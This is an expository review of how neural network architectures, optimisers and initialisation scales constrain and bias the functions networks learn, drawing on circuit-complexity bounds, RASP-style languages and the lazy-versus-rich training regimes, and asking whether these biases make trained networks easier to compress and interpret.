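# How architecture and training settings constrain the functions neural networks learn, and whether this makes them easier to compress and explain

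## Architecture, training settings and the functions a network can learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Before training, engineers choose the network's architecture, which is its fixed structure of layers, connections, activation functions, and any rules that make several connections share one weight. They also choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the number of neurons in a layer or the size of each weight change.

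The architecture makes some functions impossible for the network to compute, and architecture and hyperparameters together make some of the remaining functions much more likely to result from training than others. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights, too many for anyone to read. The question is whether, and how far, these constraints push training towards functions of some orderly type. If they do, a much shorter description of a trained network might exist, perhaps even one that a person could follow.

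### Three common architectures

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the products and a learned constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because each layer would only multiply its inputs by constants and add the results.

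A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest architecture, has fully connected layers, meaning that every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The neurons' outputs are called activations, and they change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, has far fewer connections than a fully connected one. Each neuron receives only a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions use the same weights, so the layer in effect slides one small filter across the whole image.

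Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a list of numbers, for each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds its output to. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the available keys, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds a mix of the values, in those proportions, to the stream. An MLP block then transforms each token's vector separately, usually by expanding it into a much longer list and shrinking it again. Normalisation rescales the vectors along the way so that the numbers don't become too large or too small. If we ignore normalisation,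 the stream at any layer is the sum of the initial vectors and everything the attention heads and MLP blocks have added so far. Researchers who analyse trained networks value this because they can split the sum into the contributions of individual components.

### The settings of a training run

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the components of a deep learning system as an architecture, a dataset, an objective (the loss, a number that measures the error) and a learning rule. In its simplest form the learning rule is gradient descent:

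θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L points in the direction the loss L rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Batch size is the number of examples used to estimate the gradient before each step, so smaller batches give noisier steps. If the learning rate and batch size are both doubled and training takes half as many steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If the pull is very weak and training time is unlimited, training first reduces the loss as far as it can, then shrinks the weights without raising the loss.

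The initial scale of a network's random weights has a surprisingly large effect on training, as does the closely related scale of its output. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" with three. The two runs differ only in a multiplier on the student's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew considerably and clustered around the directions that the teacher uses. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call training with the small multiplier rich, because the network learns new internal features, and training with the large one lazy, because the features stay close to their random starting point.

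The optimiser determines how gradients change the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent applies the rule above to one batch at a time, while other optimisers, such as Adam, rescale the step for each weight. Engineers have mostly compared optimisers by speed, but Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice also changes what the network learns. They trained small MLPs on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in sequence. Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight alters the gradient for others, produced activations that occupied fewer dimensions than those from stochastic gradient descent or a variant of Adam, even from identical starting weights. The networks were tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues offer the case more as a thought experiment than as a general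 result, but it does show that the optimiser can affect a network's activations even when the architecture stays the same.

### From weights to functions

Every setting of the weights makes the network compute some function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, write this correspondence as a map from the set Θ of possible weight settings to the set F of functions that the network can express:

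M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ

The parameter-function map takes a network's weights and biases to the function the network computes. It generally sends many combinations of weights and biases to the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. In a ReLU network, doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

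We can use the map from parameters θ to functions to distinguish two kinds of influence. A hard constraint makes a function impossible for the network to represent, because no θ maps to it. A soft preference leaves the function available but makes training tend towards others.

Convolution places a hard constraint on the functions a layer can learn. A fully connected layer that maps a 32 × 32 black-and-white image to another 32 × 32 grid needs one weight for each pair of input and output positions, or 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, ignoring biases. A convolution with a 3 × 3 filter needs only nine. If pixels beyond the image's edge are treated as zeros, this convolution is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which 1,039,740 weights are fixed at zero and the remaining 8,836 are copies of the filter's nine weights.

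Whatever values those nine weights take, shifting the image shifts the convolutional layer's output by the same amount and otherwise leaves it unchanged, except near the border. This property is called translation equivariance. It means the layer can't respond to a vertical line in the left half of the image and ignore the same line in the right half. The fully connected layer can, and it can also reproduce the convolution exactly if its million weights take the right values.

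Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes how to turn this hard constraint into a soft preference by keeping the fully connected layer and adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the size of every weight that the convolution lacks, and with the differences between weights that the convolution would share. Training then favours a convolution but can depart from it when a better fit to the data outweighs the penalty. Wilson thinks this is usually the better design, since symmetries in real data are often only approximate.

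He also reports that trained vision transformers can end up satisfying the symmetry more closely than full convolutional networks do, even though the transformers' wiring does not impose it. In practice, full convolutional networks break the symmetry through aliasing, the distortion that arises when a network represents a fine pattern on too coarse a grid. A constraint that holds exactly for one layer therefore may not hold for the whole network, and a network without the constraint may still learn the same behaviour.

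### Why fitting the data does not fix the function

Suppose a network has to learn a function that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs. If the training data give the right answer for 100 of them, 2²⁸ functions (about 268 million) fit the data perfectly. These functions differ only on the other 28 combinations, which are the ones we need the network to answer. In real problems, the training data leave out far more inputs, because no dataset comes close to covering all possible images or sentences.

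Large networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new data. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave the images in a standard collection random labels. The networks memorised these in not much more time than they took to learn the true labels, even though random labels contain nothing to generalise from. Good results on new data do not fully determine which function a network has learned either. In *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, the optimiser determined which near-optimal function training selected, even where test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

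Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Simon and colleagues cite, rules out a single learning strategy that generalises on completely arbitrary data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical paper, likewise concludes that any learning method must have "restrictive inductive biases". *Neural Redshift* (2024) denies that an inductive bias has to restrict the set of learnable functions. It argues that MLPs have strong biases and yet are universal, meaning that a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function. The two papers disagree mainly over what counts as restrictive, since even a learner that rules nothing out must favour some answers over others when data are limited. Neural networks may have a simplicity bias, a tendency towards functions with short descriptions, which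 experiments on networks with random weights have tested.

### Short descriptions, compressible weights and explanations people can follow

"Simple" can describe the function a network computes, the weights that compute it, or an explanation of how they do so. A network can be simple in one of these senses but not in another, and people often switch between them when arguing about neural networks.

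The standard measure of a function's complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs an object and then halts. It is a form of description length, the number of bits needed to specify something under a stated code. No general procedure can compute it, so experimenters use approximations.

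A simple function can sit on top of weights that hardly compress at all. Imagine an MLP with a million random weights in its hidden layers and nothing but zeros in its last one. It outputs zero for every input. Functions do not get much simpler, yet the file of weights is almost pure noise, and a compression program can do little with it. The implication does hold in the opposite direction. Wilson gives a bound that amounts to

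K(h|A) ≤ C(h) + 2 log₂ C(h)

where C(h) is the size in bits of the compressed network and K(h|A) is the length of the shortest program for its function h, given the architecture A. A small compressed file therefore guarantees a simple function, whereas a simple function guarantees nothing about the particular weights that training happened to find.

A short description of a network's weights or function does not make the network understandable. Before training, a program typically sets the weights with a pseudorandom generator, a short routine that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of digits with no apparent pattern. The routine and the seed together specify every weight, so under the right code a million weights have a tiny description, and so does the function they compute. Finzi and colleagues explain that the output of a strong generator looks truly random to any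 observer who lacks the seed and has realistic computing power. Even someone with the seed would learn nothing from it about how the network turns inputs into outputs.

Trained networks are less extreme, and many researchers treat explanation as a kind of compression. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) rests on the idea that the more regularity a model captures, the shorter the description it allows. This is a reasonable starting point, but two groups that work with it have pointed out its limits. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) break a language model's weights into small pieces and look for the few that matter for each input. They call a short description of those weights "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation, and say nobody yet has a principled general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

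Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, split the complexity of an explanation into two terms. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and how they are connected. Interpretation complexity is how hard it is to relate those parts to ideas a person already has. Compression lowers the first term but may raise the second, for instance by replacing many plain parts with a few exotic ones. By their criterion, compression improves the explanation only if the first term falls by at least as much as the second rises. They note that in practice compression often yields interpretable parts. They expect this because they conjecture that the regularities a capable model uses are mostly ones humans can grasp, but their formal results do not depend on this conjecture.

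### Looking inside a network, and the kinds of evidence

In research that explains networks from their internals, a circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that carries out one identifiable computation, such as detecting that a phrase appeared earlier and predicting that the same continuation will follow. To test what a component does, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove it or fix its activation at zero or at its average, and see what the network can no longer do.

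Single neurons are the most obvious units to study, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions are only nearly at right angles. Researchers have built toy models that show superposition, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

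Very different kinds of research provide evidence on whether architecture and training settings lead to networks that people can describe and understand. Mathematicians prove which functions an architecture can express, and which ones training favours under idealised conditions. Some experimenters draw weights at random, without any training, and count the functions that result. Others train the same network many times, changing one setting at a time, and examine which algorithm it learns. Some researchers design models to be readable, by forcing most weights to zero or by replacing the activation functions and layers, which often makes them less accurate. Others study the neurons that ordinary training produces in standard image and language models, or measure how many bits a trained network needs. The most demanding tests check whether an explanation of how a network works makes it possible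 to prove a bound on its performance without checking every input, or to predict its average output from the weights alone.

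## Proofs about which functions an architecture can express

A convolution's hard constraint follows from its wiring, but a transformer's limits are harder to infer this way because attention can connect tokens at any distance. Theorists therefore compare transformers with simpler machines whose limits they know. If the simpler machine can imitate every transformer of some type, no transformer of that type can compute anything the machine can't, whatever its weights. These theorems cover a whole architecture, unlike compact proofs, which bound the accuracy of one trained model.

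### Transformers as shallow circuits

Theorists usually compare architectures to Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that bits pass through once, from input to output. (Here "circuit" does not mean the part of a trained network that carries out one computation.) A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, so theorists work with families that contain one circuit for every input length n.

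Circuits in the class AC⁰ use AND, OR and NOT gates. Their depth stays constant as n grows, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. The class TC⁰ adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. A single threshold gate can tell whether most of n bits are ones, which AC⁰ circuits provably cannot do for all n. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that enough processors, working in parallel, can solve in a fixed number of steps.

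Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, meaning that the number of bits in each internal number is proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the basic argument as replacing each part of a layer with a small block of gates and then joining the blocks. Averaging over n tokens is the step that needs threshold gates. Each layer becomes a fixed number of gate layers, so the circuit, like the transformer, doesn't get deeper as the input gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Processing all input tokens at once makes a transformer fast to train but keeps its computation shallow.

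If TC⁰ is smaller than P (the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time), these transformers can't solve every system of linear equations or always decide whether a given grammar generates a given string. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

The bounds also depend on the assumed precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that the bound drops from TC⁰ to AC⁰ when the number of bits is constant. Real models use a constant number, often 16 or 32, but they also have a maximum input length, and 20 bits are enough to number a million positions. Logarithmic precision is a compromise that gives the model just enough bits to average over its whole input. Chiang (2024) extends the TC⁰ bound to much higher precision in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, though he notes that these levels are far beyond what is practical.

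Another limitation is that the theorems concern exact answers on arbitrarily long inputs. Even if a theorem rules out a problem, a transformer might still solve every instance of it up to the lengths that matter in practice, or get nearly all the longer ones right.

The bound helps researchers interpret a transformer by ruling out any computation in one pass that involves a chain of dependent steps that keeps growing with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest writing the mechanisms researchers extract as threshold circuits. But a TC⁰ circuit may have an enormous number of gates, so a network isn't necessarily readable just because it belongs to this class. Merrill and Sabharwal say the restriction might help learning by narrowing the choice of functions, but that they have no evidence for this.

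### Keeping track of a changing state

Older recurrent networks read one token at a time and update an internal state, which makes them slow to train on long texts. State-space models keep the state but make the update linear, so that hardware can compute it in parallel:

h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i

Here x_i is the current input, h_i is the state, and A_i and B_i are matrices. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that two common designs, S4 and Mamba, also stay within TC⁰, although such models would seem better than transformers at following a changing situation. Writing out the recurrence turns h_i into a sum whose terms contain products of the A matrices, and TC⁰ circuits can compute these products for both designs. In S4 the matrix is the same at every step, so each product is a power of it. In Mamba the matrices are diagonal, so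 the products reduce to multiplying ordinary numbers.

Their main test problem is to work out where one of five balls ends up after a list of swaps, such as ball 1 with ball 3, then ball 3 with ball 5. This problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as theorists widely believe, no transformer, S4 or Mamba model of fixed depth can solve it for lists of every length. The same applies to tracking chess pieces when the moves are recorded only as start and end squares.

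Merrill and colleagues also trained models on a closely related problem. A one-layer recurrent network learned it at every length they tried, whereas transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. However, these three also needed more layers for an easier problem that is in TC⁰. Either the architectures can't express everything in TC⁰, or training failed to find a solution that exists. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

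A small change to the recurrence removes the limit. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate this with a two-number state and the vector k = (1, −1)/√2. The matrix I − kkᵀ replaces both numbers with their average, which destroys the difference between them. The matrix I − 2kkᵀ swaps them:

I − 2kkᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

Their recurrent layers allow such swaps and set k separately for each token. A hybrid model, which combines these layers with attention layers, can follow a series of swaps and then look up an item in a long list. If the same conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ holds, neither kind of layer can do this alone for inputs of every length. A hybrid with seven billion weights matched a comparable transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens.

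Merrill and colleagues argue that designers should make an architecture as expressive as they can while keeping it trainable and parallel. They rely on a built-in preference for simple functions to prevent overfitting. If the field follows this advice, hard constraints will rule out fewer and fewer functions, and any tendency towards orderly functions will have to come from soft preferences.

### What intermediate steps add

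Most current language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text can serve as memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length, n. Growth proportional to log n adds little. With growth proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton (a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states), which is enough for the five balls. With polynomial growth, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time.

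The proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each generated token records one step, including the symbol written and the direction of movement. To recover the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up all past movements to get that position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly modified normalisation, and the proof doesn't show that training would find these weights. Still, it means that someone interpreting the model can apply the TC⁰ limit only to the computation behind each token, because the chain as a whole may carry out a long sequential algorithm.

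### Parity and average sensitivity

Parity is whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. It is in TC⁰ because threshold gates can check whether the number of ones is exactly one, exactly three and so on, and an OR gate can combine the results. Researchers have also built by hand a transformer that computes parity. But transformers have great difficulty learning it, and those that succeed on short strings usually fail on longer ones.

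Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the gap through average sensitivity. Take a function f that maps n bits to +1 or −1. For a particular string x, let s(x, f) be the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings:

as_n(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_x s(x, f)

Flipping any bit of a 25-bit string changes its parity, so every string has a sensitivity of 25, and the average is also 25. Majority, which is whether ones outnumber zeros, is far less sensitive. Flipping a bit changes the majority only when the split is 13 to 12 and the bit is one of the 13. About 31% of strings (10,400,600 of 33,554,432) have that split, so the average sensitivity is 0.31 × 13, or about 4. As the string length n increases, parity's average sensitivity grows in proportion to n and majority's in proportion to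 √n.

Transformers have difficulty computing highly sensitive functions because attention averages over many tokens. In a string of n bits, changing one bit typically shifts an average by only about 1/n, and the network has to magnify that shift into a different answer. Large weights can do this, and so can normalisation, which divides a vector by its own spread and therefore magnifies differences when the spread is very small. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for parity, the weights, the magnification from normalisation, or both must increase as the input gets longer.

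This magnification also makes the network fragile. Suppose we nudge all the weights by a small amount in a random direction and measure the average squared change in the output. Hahn and Rofin proved that, however small the nudge, on long enough inputs the change is at least about

as_n(f)/n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity this ratio is 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority the ratio falls towards zero, so the theorem predicts no such problem. Weights that compute parity on long inputs are therefore isolated. Nearly all the settings around them compute something else, usually a much less sensitive function. Training has to hit the right setting almost exactly, and a slight miss that does no harm on short strings will ruin the answers on longer ones.

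Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as length increased. Solutions for majority and two other functions were far more robust, and their robustness changed little with length. At 25 bits, the loss on parity dropped suddenly during training just as fragility rose sharply. These curves average 39 successful runs, so transformers can learn parity at this length. The theorem describes the parameter settings near a solution rather than the path training takes, and it applies only in the limit of long inputs. It also covers only transformers in which every token can attend to every other, whereas in most language models tokens attend only to earlier ones.

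Intermediate steps help here too. If the network writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Such solutions remained robust even at around 300 bits.

Transformers have a soft preference for functions that seldom depend on every detail of the input, a tendency that also appears in untrained networks with random weights. This preference can't simply be for functions with short programs in an ordinary programming language, because parity, which depends on every input bit, can be written in one line.

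### Programming languages for transformers

Since TC⁰ includes parity, it is a poor guide to what transformers learn easily. Some researchers have instead designed small programming languages whose operations resemble a transformer's components, starting with RASP in 2021. RASP's "select" operation compares pairs of positions, much as attention compares queries with keys. Its "aggregate" operation averages the values at the selected positions, and other operations transform each position separately, as an MLP block does. But RASP also includes functions that transformers don't learn easily, since Hahn and Rofin show that a simple RASP program can compute parity.

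Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, introduced a more restricted language, C-RASP, in which programs mainly count earlier positions and compare the counts. Checking whether brackets balance is a typical task:

- O(i) = the number of opening brackets up to position i
- C(i) = the number of closing brackets up to position i
- V(i) = true if C(i) is greater than O(i)
- W(i) = the number of positions up to i where V is true
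- Accept if, at the last position, O = C and W = 0

An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over earlier tokens can compute each count in a C-RASP program. C-RASP has no operation for finding the remainder when a count is divided by two. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity.

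Their main theorem links such programs to length generalisation, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. It concerns an idealised learner. For each n, the learner starts with all transformers that have room for n tokens and match the target function on every input up to length n/2. From these it picks one with almost the smallest penalty, which adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then beyond some value of n the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. The result also holds for programs that can refer to nearby positions or to repeating patterns of positions.

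This works because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs reach that length. The proof thus assumes a soft preference for small, simple transformers, but doesn't show that ordinary training has one.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training transformers in the ordinary way on inputs up to length 50 and measuring accuracy at lengths from 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. Transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which they found a C-RASP program, and failed on the four for which they proved that no program exists. One of these four looks simple, since the task is to decide whether the last letter other than e is a b in strings of a, b and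 e. Transformers also learned to copy long strings without repeated tokens but not strings with repetitions, as the theory predicts.

Circuit classes don't predict these results. According to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), C-RASP covers strictly fewer regular languages than even AC⁰ does.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) later proved that C-RASP programs with k nested levels of counting express the same functions as fixed-precision transformers with k layers, and that each extra layer lets them express more functions. In the paper's experiments, this hierarchy closely predicted how many layers a transformer needed. The proof assumes that attention sums over all tokens before any rounding, which lets a fixed-precision model count despite the AC⁰ bound.

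*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) uses a construction that fits a program with q variables into a transformer of width 2q plus a constant. A narrower network might suffice if it represented the variables along nearly perpendicular directions, as in superposition.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, even for programs with only two levels of counting, no algorithm can compute how long the training inputs must be, which limits the practical value of the length guarantee. The required length exists, but a formula for it is known only for more restricted kinds of program.

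### From programs to weights and back

*Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It stores each variable in its own set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream. It converts comparisons between positions into attention matrices, and functions with a limited number of inputs into lookup tables. Because researchers know the compiled transformer's algorithm in advance, they can check whether an interpretability tool recovers it. Lindner and colleagues warn that compiled models are simpler than trained ones and probably easier to interpret, so a tool that passes this test may still fail on a trained model.

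Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, went in the opposite direction, from transformers to programs. They trained small transformers in the ordinary way, translated each into a RASP-like program, and removed every part that made little difference to the output. The initial program can be huge because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer transformer and 56 for a one-layer transformer. Pruning reduced both programs to the same three lines, which count how often each character appears and choose the most common.

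They counted a decompilation as successful if the short program matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the 14 formal languages where transformers generalised to longer inputs. It failed for the models that didn't generalise. So on small tasks like these, training often finds a short program when one exists, and people can read it. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but that it may contain short programs for particular jobs.

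Even when we know exactly which function a network computes, several programs may compute it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list first, while two count to detect duplicates. They turned each program into 100 transformers and compared the networks' internal activations. On a scale where 1 means that two groups of networks can't be distinguished by their activations, pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting and a counting program scored 0.01. Transformers can express all six algorithms, so a proof about expressive power can't establish which of them a given network has learned.

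## Proofs about which functions training prefers

An architecture can express many functions that fit the training data. To work out which one training will reach, theorists study networks simple enough that they can solve the equations of training. They can also work out how this depends on the initial weights, weight decay, the learning rate and the optimiser.

### A network with four weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed diagonal linear networks, in which each hidden neuron connects to only one input. With two inputs, their network computes

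f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where β₁ = u₁² − v₁² and β₂ = u₂² − v₂²

Training adjusts the four weights u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂. The squares arise because each signal passes through two layers with equal weights, and the subtraction allows β₁ and β₂ to be negative. Ordinary linear regression, which adjusts β₁ and β₂ directly, can represent the same functions, so any difference in what the two models learn is a soft preference.

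Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with output y = 2. Every pair of coefficients (β₁, β₂) with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits it perfectly, including (2, 0), (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1). Linear regression trained by gradient descent from zero ends at (0.4, 0.8), because each step changes the coefficients in the same 1:2 ratio as the inputs. This fit has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and so the smallest ℓ2 norm.

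In the diagonal network, let all four weights start at the same value α, so that the output starts at zero. Assume a squared-error loss and infinitely small steps. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the weight itself, so the weights grow or shrink like money at compound interest:

u_i = α e^(s·x_i), v_i = α e^(−s·x_i)

Here s starts at zero and rises until the network fits the example. Substituting x = (1, 2) gives

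β₁ = α²(e^(2s) − e^(−2s)), β₂ = α²(e^(4s) − e^(−4s))

If α is large, a tiny s is enough to fit the example. For small z, e^z − e^(−z) is about 2z, so β₂ is twice β₁ and the result is (0.4, 0.8), as in linear regression. If α is tiny, s has to become large, and the terms with negative exponents vanish. Then β₂ is about β₁²/α². Since β₂ ends up near 1, β₁ must end up near α, which is almost zero. Solving the equations for four values of α gives:

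| Initial scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

The limit (0, 1) is sparse, meaning it has few nonzero coefficients. It also has the smallest ℓ1 norm, or sum of absolute values, of any fit. Its norm is 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8).

Woodworth and colleagues proved the general version for any number of inputs and examples. If training reaches zero error, it reaches the perfect fit that minimises

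Q(β) = α² Σ_i q(β_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

The function q(z) is close to z²/4 when z is small and grows roughly like |z| log|z| when z is large. Q therefore behaves like the ℓ2 norm as α increases and like the ℓ1 norm as α shrinks. This penalty results from the way the network combines its weights, not from a term added to the loss.

Gradient descent finds the perfect fit nearest to its starting weights in linear regression, but in the diagonal network this holds only in the limits of very large and very small α.

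The sparse limit can also be hard to reach. In the example, α = 0.01 is small enough because one input is twice the other. If x were (1.8, 2), α would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰ to bring β₁ down to 0.01. For some problems with many inputs, halving the permitted error can require squaring an already tiny α. Very small weights also train slowly, because the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero, and training has to move away from that point.

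### Lazy and rich training

With α = 10, u₂ grows only from 10 to 10.02 during training. With α = 0.01, it grows a hundredfold, to about 1. These are the lazy and rich regimes in miniature, and the tangent kernel, often called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), describes the difference between them:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The gradients here are with respect to the weights. K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on the example x′ changes the output for x. In the four-weight network it starts as

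K(x, x′) = 8α²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)

In the lazy case, K barely changes, so the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients at the start of training. Gradient descent then finds the fit with the smallest norm for that fixed kernel. In the rich case with α = 0.01, the factor in front of the first input grows about 50-fold. The factor in front of the second grows about 5,000-fold, so the network becomes far more responsive to the second input, which is the one it uses.

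Researchers can therefore learn little about a network's algorithm from its hidden features if training was fully lazy. The rich solution in this example also has a shorter description, because "output the second input" is almost a complete description of it.

Whether the sparse solution is better depends on the problem. If only r of d inputs matter, the number of examples needed to generalise well is proportional to r log d in the sparse limit and to d in the lazy limit. For r = 5 and d = 10,000, that is about 46 examples versus 10,000, up to constant factors. But if the true coefficients in the small example were (0.4, 0.8), preferring sparsity would give the wrong answer.

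Woodworth and colleagues report that deep ReLU networks behave in a qualitatively similar way. In their experiments, standard initial scales put these networks at the edge of the lazy regime, which they suggest is a good compromise between generalisation and speed. The initial scale also affects grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after memorising its training data.

The relative sizes of the initial weights matter as well. If different inputs start with different weights, the lazy solution changes, because the norm it minimises gives each input its own factor. The rich limit stays the same. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) examines networks in which a neuron's incoming weight u and outgoing weight v start at different sizes. It measures the imbalance by

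(|v|/|u| − 1) / (|v|/|u| + 1)

This measure of imbalance is 0 when the two weights are equal and approaches 1 or −1 when one is much larger. A strong imbalance moves training towards the lazy regime, even when the product of the weights is unchanged. On a problem with a sparse solution, balanced weights gave the best results.

### Width, depth and the type of loss

Chizat and colleagues showed that a large initial scale can put a network of any width in the lazy regime, which earlier work had attributed to width. Their argument covers homogeneous models, in which multiplying every weight by a constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Many ReLU networks have this property, but transformers generally do not, because of normalisation and the way attention turns scores into proportions.

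Width still matters, because it can make training lazy without a large output. When thousands of weights move together, each needs to move only a little. In a network that multiplies two matrices with random entries and has k hidden neurons, each output is a sum of k products with random signs. These mostly cancel, so the output's typical size is proportional to √k. The squares of the weights behind it don't cancel, so their sum is proportional to k. The initial output scale multiplied by √k determines whether training is lazy. With 10,000 neurons and an output scale of 0.1, this is 10, so training can be fairly lazy even though the network's output starts near zero.

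Woodworth and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks under a restriction on the data that diagonal measurement matrices satisfy. They also found the same transition when they tested filling in the missing entries of a matrix, a problem that violates the restriction.

A network's parametrisation, which includes the rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates as the network gets wider, can determine whether training is lazy at very large widths. Simon and colleagues discuss one such rule, the maximal-update parametrisation (µP), as part of a theory of hyperparameters. Under µP, features keep changing during training however wide the network is, so infinite width alone does not make training lazy.

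Depth makes the sparse limit easier to reach. If the coefficients are u_i^D − v_i^D, where D is the number of layers, the limits for large and tiny α are the same for every D ≥ 2. But when D ≥ 3, α doesn't have to be exponentially small to get close to the sparse limit.

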